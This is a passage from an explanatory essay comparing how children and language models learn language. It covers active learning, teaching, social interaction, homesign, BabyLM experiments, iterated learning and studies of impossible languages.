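Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and measured how quickly they learned individual words. The models' κ stayed close to 1, so part of the gap may arise during childhood, as children become better learners and models don't. Children could improve because they learn how to learn or because their memory matures. Some of their acceleration may also reflect better pronunciation of words they already know rather than faster learning, because the data came from parents' reports of which words their children said.

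### Learning a language from one book

If a two-year-old already has a rich prior, it might be fairer to compare the child with a model that also has one. A trained model often needs very few examples to learn something in context. The commenter who objected to loss as a measure suggested that models learn languages this way much more efficiently than people do. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that networks do about as well as people when compared on these equal terms, for example at learning an unknown language from a book.

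Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language from the Indonesian part of New Guinea. There is almost no Kalamang on the web, so a model can hardly have learned it in training. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a word list, about 400 translated sentences and material from a Kalamang grammar, and asked them to translate new sentences. Tanzer, who didn't know Kalamang either, studied the same materials and took the test himself. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how many short strings of letters a translation shares with the correct one.

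| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Tanzer | 51.6 | 57.0 |

A year later, Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole grammar at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as Tanzer had. The model had only a few hundred pages of material about the language.

It is less clear that the language model learned the grammar. In 2024, Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that nearly all of the benefit came from the examples. A small translation model trained on the same examples did about as well. The language model may therefore have been matching words and phrases to translations it had been shown, which is useful but falls short of what a child does with a first language. One person's score is also weak evidence about people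 in general.

Even a perfect score would have answered only part of Patel's question. Tanzer and the model both started learning Kalamang with strong priors about how languages work, which let them learn a lot from a few hundred sentences. Tanzer had built his priors from perhaps a few hundred million words, while the model had needed trillions of tokens. According to Frank, models trained on human amounts of text could not, as of 2023, learn from examples in a prompt at all.

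## Social interaction and active learning as rivals to innate structure

Children can influence what they hear next, which a model reading a fixed text cannot do. A two-year-old can point at a dog, demand the same story again or babble until somebody answers, and adults may adjust what they say to suit the child. Perhaps children need fewer words than models because the words they hear are better chosen, in which case less of the difference would need to be explained by innate structure.

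### Choosing the next question

In *active learning*, the learner chooses which examples to ask about. Suppose a hidden threshold divides a line from 0 to 1, so that every point below it is a "no" and every point above it is a "yes". The learner can ask about the midpoint first, which rules out half the line, then about the midpoint of the remaining half, and so on. After ten questions, the learner has narrowed the threshold's location to 1/2^10, or 1/1,024, of the line.

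If the points come at random, the learner knows only that the threshold lies between its highest "no" and its lowest "yes". After n examples, this gap has an average width of

2 / (n + 2)

so narrowing it to one part in 1,024 takes about 2,000 examples. Most of them are wasted. Once the gap is a hundredth of the line, 99 out of 100 new examples fall outside it and add nothing.

| Width of the gap | Chosen questions | Random examples |
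|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 3 | 14 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | about 2,000 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 20 | about 2 million |

An advantage that grows like this could in theory explain the whole difference between how much data children need and how much models need, as the essayist Gwern Branwen notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*.

But a threshold on a line is an unusually favourable case. If one of 1,024 closed boxes contains a prize and each question opens one box, finding the prize takes about 512 questions on average, whether the order is chosen carefully or at random. In 2005 the computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta showed that some common kinds of rule behave like the boxes, at least in the worst case.

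Active learning also needs a prior. The learner could skip half the line after one answer only because it knew there was a single threshold. Choosing good questions therefore makes a fitting prior more useful but cannot replace it.

It is also hard to see how a child would use this method to learn grammar. A child would learn the most about yes/no questions by saying "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" and seeing whether anyone objects. None of the children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment asked a question like this, and adults correct children's grammar too rarely for this to be a good strategy.

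### What children choose to learn from

Branwen doubts that active learning explains much, because children don't seem very good at choosing what to watch or try. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and when they explore a game or a computer, they seem to act largely at random. His mother told him that as a child he spent weeks making Mario jump into the game's first pit, just to hear the sound effect. An adult who thought about what to try next would learn much faster.

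Repetition may be more useful than he allows. In 2011 Jessica Horst and colleagues read stories containing invented words to three-year-olds. Some children heard the same story repeatedly and others heard different stories, but all heard each new word equally often. The children who heard the same story learned more words. A familiar story may leave a child with less to work out at once, so the best example for a small child need not be the most informative one for an ideal learner.

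Some direct evidence also suggests that children learn more from what they choose. In 2014 Katarina Begus, Teodora Gliga and Victoria Southgate showed 16-month-olds pairs of unfamiliar objects, waited for them to point at one, and then demonstrated how to use one of the two. The infants copied the demonstration better when it involved the object they had pointed at. But nobody has measured a benefit of this kind anywhere near large enough to explain a 100,000-fold gap.

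Branwen adds that children may not be especially efficient at learning languages. He thinks an adult who studied seriously for hours every day would not take 18 years to reach native proficiency. He may be right, but the adult already speaks a language and can read, so we can infer little from the comparison about how anyone learns a first language.

### Learning from a helpful teacher

Learning from a teacher can take even fewer examples than asking questions. A teacher who knows where the threshold is can reveal it with two labeled points, one just below it and one just above. The learner doesn't need to know that it is being taught, because the labels show that the threshold lies between the two points.

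In other cases, the learner gains information from knowing that a teacher chose the examples. Suppose a rule covers a run of consecutive whole numbers between 1 and 100, and the learner finds out that 20 and 60 are both in it. There are 820 runs that fit. If someone picked the two numbers without regard to the rule, all 820 remain equally likely. If the numbers are random draws from the run, the size principle favours shorter runs, but the probability that the run is exactly 20 to 60 is still only about 0.3%. If a helpful teacher picked them, the learner can be fairly sure that the run is exactly 20 to 60, because a teacher with two examples would show where it starts and ends.

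Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths gave a mathematical account of this reasoning in 2014. The teacher prefers examples that would lead the learner to the right hypothesis, and the learner takes that preference into account:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis, d is a set of examples, and a larger α means the teacher chooses more carefully. Each equation depends on the other, so the researchers solved them together. They also asked people to teach each other the position of a hidden rectangle. Teachers tended to mark points near opposite corners, and learners tended to guess rectangles that fitted tightly around the points.

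György Gergely and Gergely Csibra think that human infants are born ready to be taught. According to their theory of *natural pedagogy*, infants treat eye contact, the sound of their name and the sing-song voice that adults use with babies as signs that someone is about to teach them something of general use. If they are right, an explanation of language learning that relies on teaching still assumes an innate bias, though one about people rather than grammar.

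Trusting a teacher also has a drawback. In 2011 Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschoolers a toy that could squeak, light up, play music and show a hidden mirror. When an adult said she would show how the toy worked and made it squeak, the children mostly just made it squeak. When she seemed to set off the squeak by accident, or broke off her lesson to leave the room, they explored more widely. The children who saw the complete lesson reasonably inferred that a good teacher would have shown them anything else the toy did, but this was wrong, so they missed most of the toy's functions.

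Adults may well teach children words in this way, but they don't seem to teach them grammar. A teacher trying to teach the main-clause rule would ask questions like "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" early and often. Legate and Yang found none in the speech to Nina and Adam that they counted. A child who assumed its parents were carefully teaching it grammar might even conclude, from never hearing these questions, that English doesn't have them.

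### Live speakers and prompt replies

Experiments suggest that infants learn more from people who respond to them, though most of this evidence concerns sounds and single words. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu had Mandarin speakers read to and play with American nine-month-olds. After twelve sessions, or about five hours, the infants could distinguish two Mandarin consonants about as well as infants growing up in Taiwan. Infants who heard the same speakers and material on video or sound recordings showed no measurable learning.

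The live speakers might have helped in several ways, for example by looking at what they named, by responding to the infant or by being interesting. Later studies have tried to separate these possibilities. In 2014 Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff found that two-year-olds learned new verbs from an adult on a video call, but not from a recording of an adult's call with another child. The children therefore needed the adult to respond to them, but not to be in the room.

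In 2018 Sarah Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl let nine-month-olds start Mandarin videos by touching a screen. Brain recordings suggested that the infants learned more about the sounds when another infant was with them. The other infant spoke no Mandarin, so its presence must have helped them attend to the videos rather than given them better information about the language.

In 2008, Michael Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade tested whether the timing of mothers' replies affects how infants babble. They asked some mothers to respond as soon as their nine-month-olds babbled, and others to respond on a schedule copied from another mother and infant. Both groups of infants heard similar speech, but only those who got prompt replies changed their babbling to follow the pattern of their mothers' speech, such as a consonant followed by a vowel. These infants seem to have picked up a general pattern,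 since they did not just copy particular sounds.

Infants can also affect how difficult their input is. Steven Elmlinger, Goldstein and Marisa Casillas reported in 2023 that caregivers in the United States and in a Mayan village in Mexico used simpler speech when answering an infant's babble than at other times. An infant who babbles thus gets easier examples without knowing which examples would be useful.

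All of these experiments were small, and researchers have mostly followed them up with new designs rather than large exact repeats, so the size of the effects is uncertain. The experiments also do not address islands, binding or the main-clause rule. They do provide good evidence that infants learn more from a word that comes at the right moment than from the same word played over a loudspeaker, which is a reason not to treat the words a child hears as equivalent to the tokens a model is trained on.

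### Children whom adults seldom talk to

If children needed conversation with adults to learn to talk, those who get little of it should learn much later. In 2019 Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues estimated that among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian lowlands, people spoke directly to children under four for less than a minute per daylight hour. The estimate comes from brief observations, which may miss short remarks.

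Recordings from other communities also show large differences in how much people talk to young children. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, cite a comparison in which toddlers heard 605 utterances an hour addressed to them in Chicago and 55 in a Yucatec Mayan village. Among the Tseltal, another Mayan people in southern Mexico, adults and older children speak to children under three for about 3.6 minutes an hour. These young children hear another 21 minutes an hour of talk between other people, so about 15% of the speech around them is addressed to them.

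Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, made day-long recordings of ten Tseltal children. Children there begin to babble, say words and combine them at about the usual ages. However, these milestones are a rather crude measure of how a child's surroundings affect language learning. *Early consonant production in Tseltal and Yélî* (2021) points out that some, such as the start of babbling, vary little with those surroundings, whereas vocabulary varies more.

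Foushee and Srinivasan therefore tested which words Tseltal infants understand. Most of these infants spend their days in a sling on their mother's back. Each infant saw two pictures, such as a baby and some corn, while its mother, with her eyes closed, named one of them. The score is the share of time the infant looked at a picture when its mother named it, minus the share when she named the other picture, so zero means no sign of understanding. The 21 infants averaged 0.11, and 17 scored above zero. The table compares their scores with those from an earlier American study that used a similar method.

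| Age | American infants | Tseltal infants |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 months | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 10–13 months | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 14–16 months | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The groups are too small and too different to compare closely, but they show no sign of the long delay expected if infants learned only from speech addressed to them.

A second experiment used four respectful greetings that Tseltal adults exchange but never say to infants. After hearing a greeting, the infants looked more at the kind of face that matched it, such as an old woman's. This suggests that they learned from overheard speech, but the result is statistically weak. The average score was 0.14, with 11 of 15 infants above zero, which could be chance. Another analysis gave a very strong result, but it counted looking time in slices of a fiftieth of a second. Neighbouring slices usually belong to the same look, so this analysis probably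 overstates the evidence.

Directed speech may still matter a lot. Foushee and Srinivasan acknowledge that several studies have linked the amount of directed speech children hear to their later vocabulary, and that none has found such a link for overheard speech. Casillas and colleagues found that Tseltal children hear directed speech in bursts, at nearly four times the average rate, so a few rich minutes might account for much of their learning. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech*, Casillas warns against concluding that directed speech doesn't matter.

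Still, Tseltal adults seldom name things for infants or answer their babbling, and the children learn the language anyway. This makes it hard to argue that frequent teaching and prompt replies take the place of innate structure. But it doesn't show that the children have innate grammar, since they overhear plenty of ordinary sentences.

### Children who invent structure

Deaf children who cannot hear the speech around them and whose parents don't sign communicate with gestures of their own, which linguists call *homesign*. Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues have studied such children since the 1970s. The children order their gestures consistently, for example by putting the thing acted on before the action, and they combine several ideas in one "sentence". Their mothers' gestures have much less of this structure. In 1998 Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander reported that homesigners in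 the United States and Taiwan structured their gestures more like each other's than like their own mothers'.

This is the hardest case for explaining language learning by well-chosen data. No adult can have taught the children these patterns, because no adult around them used the patterns consistently. The structure must come at least partly from the children. Their contribution could come from how people think about events in general, rather than from a bias specific to language.

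Conversation doesn't seem to drive the process either. In 2017 Emily Carrigan and Marie Coppola found that mothers of adult homesigners in Nicaragua understood their children's descriptions of simple events rather poorly, and worse than deaf users of American Sign Language who had never met the homesigners. If mother and child had built the system together, the mother should have understood the descriptions better than strangers did.

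But homesigners on their own do not develop a full language, and events in Nicaragua suggest that they need other signers and younger children who learn from them. Few deaf Nicaraguans knew each other before new schools in Managua brought them together from the late 1970s. The pupils pooled their gestures, and younger children who arrived later learned this shared signing and made it more systematic.

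Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek documented one such change in 2004. They asked people to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a hill. Hearing Nicaraguans used a single gesture to show rolling and descending, since the two happen at once. The first pupils sometimes used one sign for rolling followed by another for descending, and later pupils did so most of the time. Separate signs are more useful because a signer can combine them with others to describe new events.

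The later pupils thus produced more structure than they had received, as homesigners do. They also needed other signers, and the language became richer as new children learned it. Innate biases and social interaction are therefore not really rivals here, because the children's biases supplied patterns and the community gave them people to share those patterns with.

### Networks that watch and networks that talk

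Researchers can also give a network some of what children get from the world. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained one on 61 hours of video from a camera on a single child's head, together with transcripts of what people said to the child. The network learns to match each utterance to a frame from the same moment. It turns both into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. In a batch of N frames and N utterances, the probability it assigns to the right utterance for frame i is

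exp(s_ii / τ) / [exp(s_i1 / τ) + … + exp(s_iN / τ)]

where s_ij is the similarity between frame i and utterance j, and τ is a constant that determines how much small differences matter. Training raises this probability, and also the probability of the right frame for each utterance. The network has no built-in grammar. It averages the words of an utterance and ignores their order.

The researchers then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four frames to choose from. It chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. CLIP, a model trained on vastly more images and text, got 66.7%.

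Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the work with automatically generated transcripts for three children and tested the networks on 41 common words. The networks scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things not in view. Tseltal infants may learn a good deal from this kind of talk, but the networks learned less from it.

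These networks went over their data many times, which children cannot do. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that a network can learn to match words to objects in a single pass through the video in its original order. Another successor, *Objects Before Words* (2026), adds a bias towards objects. Its model picks out possible objects in each frame, follows them for a few moments and matches utterances to those objects rather than to whole frames. This built-in structure raised the score by only 2.6 percentage points.

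These networks were passive learners in that they had no control over what they saw, but the child's choices had already shaped the video. Children turn towards things that interest them and hold them close. The experiments show that one child's experience contains enough information to learn some common nouns. Measuring how much the child's choices helped would require a comparison with an equal amount of video that nobody had chosen.

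The BabyLM Challenge tried to simulate conversation more directly with an interaction track in 2025, in which a small model could learn from a larger one's feedback. In the organizers' example, which used GPT-2, the small model continued a passage, the larger model corrected the continuation, and the small model trained on the corrected version and learned to prefer it to its own. In the winning entry, the small model wrote stories and the larger model marked them for readability, coherence and creativity. The table gives average scores from *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. "Human-likeness" includes how well a model predicts people's reading times.

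| Model | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary training | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-2, with corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 |
| Winner of the interaction track | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| GPT-BERT, ordinary training | 62.7 | 24.2 |

Feedback made GPT-2 slightly more human-like but no better at language. Changing the network's design helped far more. The BabyLM organizers concluded that interaction was not yet as effective as ordinary training on text. They dropped the separate interaction track for 2026, partly because few people had entered, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*.

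Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model only on conversations between children and caregivers. It scored 64% at telling a child's real reply from a random one, compared with 58% for the BabyLM organizers' model. On BLiMP, a test of English grammar, it scored only 56%, compared with 72%. The organizers' model had trained on the full BabyLM text, which is larger and more varied, so the difference isn't all due to dialogue. Further training on real replies raised the model's score on the reply test to 68% but didn't improve its grammar. Rewarding it for replies that a larger model rated as suitable didn't improve its grammar either.

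Padovani and colleagues cite several other studies in which practice at communicating also improved communication and little else. In one, Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi rewarded a model for avoiding the kinds of sentence that make parents ask what a child meant. The model produced fewer ungrammatical sentences, but its scores on grammar tests hardly changed.

I would be cautious about applying these results to children. The models' feedback was a score out of five from a larger model, which is a poor substitute for what a child learns when a parent misunderstands and hands over the wrong toy. The models also had no goals that better language would have helped them reach. But so far, nobody has shown that interaction closes much of the gap between the amount of data models need and the amount children need.

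### What a fixed archive leaves out

A learner that has only a fixed archive can still choose what to read next. Bazin and colleagues report that sorting a model's training text by hand from simple to complex has not consistently helped, while letting the model's progress determine the order has had a substantial effect. However, the 2025 winner of the Strict-Small track, which concentrated on words it predicted poorly, scored only one point higher on language tasks than the best GPT-BERT model (58.3 against 57.3).

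Choosing the order in which to read the archive can save reading time but cannot add evidence. If the archive contains 2,000 random points on the line, the gap around the threshold will be about a thousandth of the line after the learner has read them all, in any order. Asking about one more point could halve that gap. Similarly, a single experiment or a remark to a native speaker might separate two hypotheses that fit the archive equally well.

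The archive may still contain teaching, since textbook writers choose their examples carefully, but they choose them for a particular reader. A recipe for experienced cooks doesn't mention that the oven gets hot, and someone who took it for a complete lesson might infer that it doesn't. Bonawitz and colleagues found that preschoolers avoid this kind of mistake. Children who overheard an adult teaching another child explored the toy less, but children who watched an adult teaching another adult did not. They seemed to understand that the lesson wasn't meant for someone who knew as little as they did. A learner with only an archive would need some idea of what the intended readers already knew to make the same allowance.

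## Why a child's prior fits human language

Children's bias towards structure-dependent rules helps them only because human languages have such rules. Their prior may fit because human brains evolved to suit language, or because languages changed to suit human brains.

### Brains that adapt and languages that adapt

Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued in 1990 that the human brain evolved for language by natural selection. Language seemed to them as intricate as the eye, and they knew of no other process that could produce such complexity. Many rules of grammar look arbitrary, but they argued that evolution could still favour them because speakers need to share the same rules. They compared this to two modems, which could use many different settings to communicate as long as both used the same ones. Once most speakers followed a rule, a child born expecting it would have an advantage.

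In 2008 Christiansen and Chater, in *Language as shaped by the brain*, raised three objections:

- Human groups spread across the world and their languages diverged. If genes had adapted to local grammar, children should learn their ancestors' language most easily, but they seem about equally ready to learn any language.
- Genes should have adapted to the details of a particular language, such as its word order and sounds. It would be odd for them to encode only abstract principles.
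- Languages change much faster than genes. A convention would usually disappear before a gene that favoured it could spread.

Christiansen and Chater's last objection, which they call the problem of the "moving target", applies only to rules that change. If every language has always grouped words into phrases, genes had plenty of time to adapt to that. They allow for genetic adaptation to stable features that help people communicate, but not to arbitrary ones.

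Some researchers think the fit arose mainly because languages adapted to people. Forms that are easy to learn, say and understand tend to spread, and the others die out. For example, English speakers tend to put short phrases before long ones, which reduces the load on memory, and in Japanese the tendency to put long phrases first has the same effect.

Binding may have a similar origin. "Himself" is more specific than "him", so a speaker who says "John saw him" suggests that John saw someone else. Over time, this inference could have become a rule. Chater and Christiansen (2010), in *Language Acquisition Meets Language Evolution*, point out that in Old English, "he saw him" could still mean that he saw himself. This is some evidence against a fixed innate rule, though they admit that their account is incomplete.

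### Guessing what other people will guess

Chater and Christiansen distinguish two kinds of learning. *N-induction* is learning how the natural world works, such as how a thrown ball moves. *C-induction* is learning to do as other learners do, such as nodding to say "yes". A child who misjudges the ball will miss it, whatever other people believe. But the meaning of a nod is a convention, and in Greece it can mean "no", so the child only has to use it the way other people do.

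They illustrate the difference with the sequence 1, 2, 3. If a natural process produced it, the next number could be almost anything, such as 2, 3 or 5. But if the task is to continue it as other people would, the answer is clearly 4. A learner's biases, though an unreliable guide to nature, are a good guide to people who share them.

The economist Thomas Schelling found a similar effect when he asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Most of them lived around New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains arrive at Grand Central, so similar experience probably helped them as much as similar brains.

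Chater and Christiansen argue that learning a language is mostly C-induction, or learning to coordinate with other people, because earlier learners made the language that a child has to learn. This explains why the patterns a child finds natural are common in languages. The child's prior helps less where languages differ. A child in Athens may find it equally natural for a nod to mean yes or no, and must still learn which meaning people there use.

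### Passing a language down a chain

In *iterated learning*, each learner acquires a language from examples produced by an earlier learner, who acquired it in the same way. In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analyzed the case where all the learners are Bayesian, have the same prior, and pick a language at random with probabilities equal to the posterior. They showed that, in the long run, the probability that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke.

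Suppose there are two possible languages. Speakers of language A put the verb before its object ("eat fish") in 80% of sentences, and speakers of language B put it after the object ("fish eat") in 80%. Learners have a prior of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and each hears two sentences from one parent.

| What the learner hears | Chance if the parent speaks A | Chance if the parent speaks B | Posterior for A |
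|---|---|---|---|
| Verb first both times | 64% | 4% | 96% |
| One of each | 32% | 32% | 60% |
| Verb last both times | 4% | 64% | 9% |

About 19% of A speakers' children end up speaking B, and about 29% of B speakers' children end up speaking A. If 60 families out of 100 speak A and 40 speak B, about 11 families switch in each direction, so the totals stay the same. If all 100 families start with B, on average 29 speak A after one generation, 43 after two and 58 after five.

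The same reasoning works for any number of languages. If the parents' languages already follow the prior, the sentences d that children hear occur with exactly the probabilities p(d) that the children expect. The probability that a child adopts language h is then

Σ_d p(h | d) p(d) = p(h)

which is the prior again. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that such a chain is a form of *Gibbs sampling*, a standard way for computers to draw random samples from a distribution.

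Simon Kirby, Mike Dowman and Griffiths showed in 2007 that the result changes if learners always choose the most likely language. In the example, such a learner chooses B only after hearing the verb last both times. A child of an A speaker switches to B 4% of the time, while a child of a B speaker switches to A 36% of the time. In the long run, 90% of families speak A, although the prior for A is 0.6. Any prior for A between 0.5 and about 0.94 would give the same 90%.

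A feature that nearly all languages share is therefore weak evidence of a strong innate constraint, since a slight preference could have produced it over many generations. But a slight preference would not help an individual child much, because starting at 0.6 to 0.4 instead of even odds is equivalent to only about 0.6 bits of evidence. To learn from little data, children need biases that are strong as well as shared, and Chater and Christiansen agree that stronger biases make learning easier.

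These simple chains also leave out the histories of real languages. Chater and Christiansen note that some changes are hard to reverse, so where a language ends up can depend on where it started.

### Chains of people in the laboratory

Kalish and colleagues tested the theory in 2007 by teaching people how one quantity depended on another and using each person's answers to teach the next. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), within four generations people answered as if the two quantities rose together in a straight line, whatever relationship the first person was taught.

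In 2008 Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith did something similar with an invented language. They made 27 pictures by combining three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement, and gave each picture a random name. The first person in each chain learned the names of about half the pictures and then had to name all 27. The next person learned from a selection of those answers, and so on for ten people. The participants did not know that anyone would learn from their answers.

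The languages became much easier to learn, partly because they lost most of their words. In one chain, people ended up using "tuge" for everything that moved sideways. In a second experiment, the researchers prevented this by removing duplicates from the lessons, so that each person learned a different name for every picture they saw. These languages developed words with reusable parts. In one, the beginning of a word gave the colour and the ending gave the movement, so a person who had learned some of the words could name pictures they had never seen.

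This structure emerged without planning because people had to name more pictures than they had learned, and whatever they could not remember or work out was lost. *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (2015) describes computer models in which giving each generation little data also favours reusable parts. In later chains, the researchers did not need to remove duplicates. Kirby and colleagues found in 2015 that languages kept their distinctions and developed reusable parts if people also had to use them to communicate.

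The participants already spoke languages with reusable parts, which may have influenced what they invented. Kallini and Potts (2025) point out in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* that experiments with artificial languages cannot avoid this problem. The deaf pupils in Nicaragua are better evidence in this respect because they had little experience of any established language when they began to split rolling and descending into separate signs.

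### What cultural selection may leave unexplained

Linguists who believe in innate grammar can accept that people prefer words with reusable parts because such words are useful. Their case rests more on restrictions that bring no obvious benefit and seldom show up in speech. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* gives parasitic gaps and the *that-trace effect* as examples. In the second case, English speakers can ask "Who did you say loves Sue?" and "Who did you say that Sue loves?", but not "Who did you say that loves Sue?" The last question is easy to understand, so it is unclear what speakers gain by avoiding it.

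Colin Phillips looked for such questions in 11,308 utterances addressed to children.

| Type of question | Without "that" | With "that" |
|---|---|---|
| "Who did you say Sue loves?" | 159 | 2 |
| "Who did you say loves Sue?" | 13 | 0 |

Finding no "that" in 13 questions of the second type is weak evidence, because there would be an 85% chance of this even if "that" were equally common in both types. A child who hears 2.5 million utterances would hear about 2,900 questions of the second type. At the same rate, about 36 of them should include "that", and finding none would give an ideal learner about 50 bits of evidence against the form. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from only two examples. The child would also need some reason to compare these two types of question.

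Cultural selection can preserve a rule only if each generation either hears enough evidence for it or is already inclined to follow it. The rarer the evidence, the more the rule's survival depends on that inclination. The same problem arises with the structure-dependent meaning of "Can eagles that fly eat?", because speakers would have a use for asking whether eagles that can fly eat, a meaning the grammar rules out.

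Chomsky later proposed that evolution added little more than one operation, *Merge*, which combines two items into a phrase and can combine that phrase with something else. This offers an answer to the moving-target objection, because a single genetic change might have been enough, without long adaptation to any language.

Chater and Christiansen reply that this leaves nativists with a dilemma. If only Merge is innate, children must acquire binding and similar rules in some other way, and linguists were wrong to say that they couldn't. If all those rules are innate, they are far too complicated to have arisen by chance. A nativist might answer that the rules follow from Merge and general limits on how brains compute. That would bring the two sides closer, because both would explain grammar partly by limits that are not specific to language.

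Griffiths and Kalish's result cannot show whether the prior is innate grammar or a general limit on memory, because either could be the prior in their equations, and either would shape languages over time.

### Whether networks share the fit

In 2023 Chomsky and two colleagues wrote that language models cannot distinguish possible human languages from *impossible* ones, which no child could acquire naturally. A standard example is a language with a rule that depends on counting words. If models learn such languages as easily as human ones, they lack the child's prior, and their success with English is little evidence of how children learn.

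Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by training copies of GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of English, which included:

- sentences with their words in random order
- sentences shuffled according to a fixed pattern
- sentences with all or part of their words reversed
- sentences in which the marker for a verb's ending came four words late

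The model learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, and random order was the hardest to learn. The late marker made only a tiny difference to the overall scores, but a closer test showed that the model predicted the marker best when it came right after the verb. Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 has a bias towards *information locality*, which means that words that help predict each other are close together. This would explain why shuffling did much more harm than the counting rule.

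Later studies partly confirmed these results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences in 12 languages. The original language was almost always easier for the model than its altered versions, but Italian was no easier than Italian with each pair of neighbouring words swapped. Nor were real languages always easier than impossible ones based on other languages. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder than English with its words shuffled in groups of three.

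Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found even less of a preference. They altered nine languages in six ways, and GPT-2 learned the original more easily in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. However, two of the alterations are weak tests, because reversing a whole sentence leaves it just as predictable in principle and swapping the first and third words changes very little. GPT-2 learned the original more easily in only 4 of the 18 comparisons with these alterations, but in 24 of the other 36, which is still far from a clear boundary between the original and altered languages. Ziv and colleagues also prepared the text and trained the model differently from Kallini and colleagues, which may explain some of the disagreement.

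McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, directly tested whether language models learn more easily from nearby symbols. They mixed several simple sequences together so that neighbouring symbols gave no information about each other, and varied how far back the model had to look. GPT-2 eventually predicted every sequence almost as well as possible, but it took longer to learn when the useful symbols were further away. This preference for nearby symbols can matter a lot when a learner has little data, even if it would disappear with enough data.

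Human learners may also differ less from models than researchers in this debate assume. Bowers and Mitchell, in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), argue that models lack human-like priors because they learn many impossible languages as well as real ones. But *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics by co-authors of the Kallini study, cites a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues in which adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. However, adults in a lesson may not learn as infants do, and these adults may have treated the rules as a puzzle. Leivada and colleagues, in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), add that linguists still have no solid theory of which languages are impossible.

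*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* proposes a better test. Researchers would compare real grammatical patterns with similar patterns that no language has, and check which ones a learner without built-in linguistic biases learns more easily. Ideally, they would put that learner in a simulation of cultural evolution, where speakers would also need to communicate and small differences could grow over generations. In the two-language example, a 60% preference became a 90% majority. The paper leaves the simulation for future work. In its simpler experiments on English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew, swapping the first and third words made every language slightly easier for the network to learn. This gave little support to the idea that a learner without linguistic biases could explain which patterns languages have.

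### Whose language a child can learn

How much a shared prior helps a learner depends on who made the language. Suppose the 1,024 hypotheses of the earlier example are languages, and the learner with the strong prior gives four of them a probability of 24% each and spreads the remaining 4% evenly over the others. The table shows how much evidence each learner needs on average to bring the true language to even odds.

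| Where the language comes from | Learner with the strong prior | Learner with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| A long chain of Bayesian learners with the same strong prior | about 2 bits | 10 bits |
| A random choice among the 1,024 | about 15 bits | 10 bits |

The strong prior saves about eight bits on a language made by similar learners but adds nearly five on a language chosen at random. A child's success with a small sample of speech is therefore evidence about learners who resemble the people who made the language, not about equally intelligent learners with different biases. Chater and Christiansen make a similar point about binding, which they say would be extraordinarily hard to learn if it came from the language of intelligent aliens.

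A learner can also share only some human biases. GPT-2 works through a sentence in order, as a listener does, and McInnerney and colleagues suggest that this may be why it favours local patterns. They found no such preference in DeBERTa, a network that learns by filling in hidden words. If they are right, a machine could acquire part of the human prior just by processing language in order, even if it has little else in common with people.

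## Reading other minds through a shared cognitive architecture

A shared prior can help people understand each other's behaviour as well as each other's language, often from very little evidence. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a box with a door, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described the film purely in terms of shapes. Most of the others told a story about people, often with the large triangle as a bully.

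The students evidently had a strong prior that things moving this way have intentions, so they saw anger and fear in shapes that had neither. Their responses to the film show how readily people see minds, but not how accurately people read real ones.

### Judging strangers from short clips

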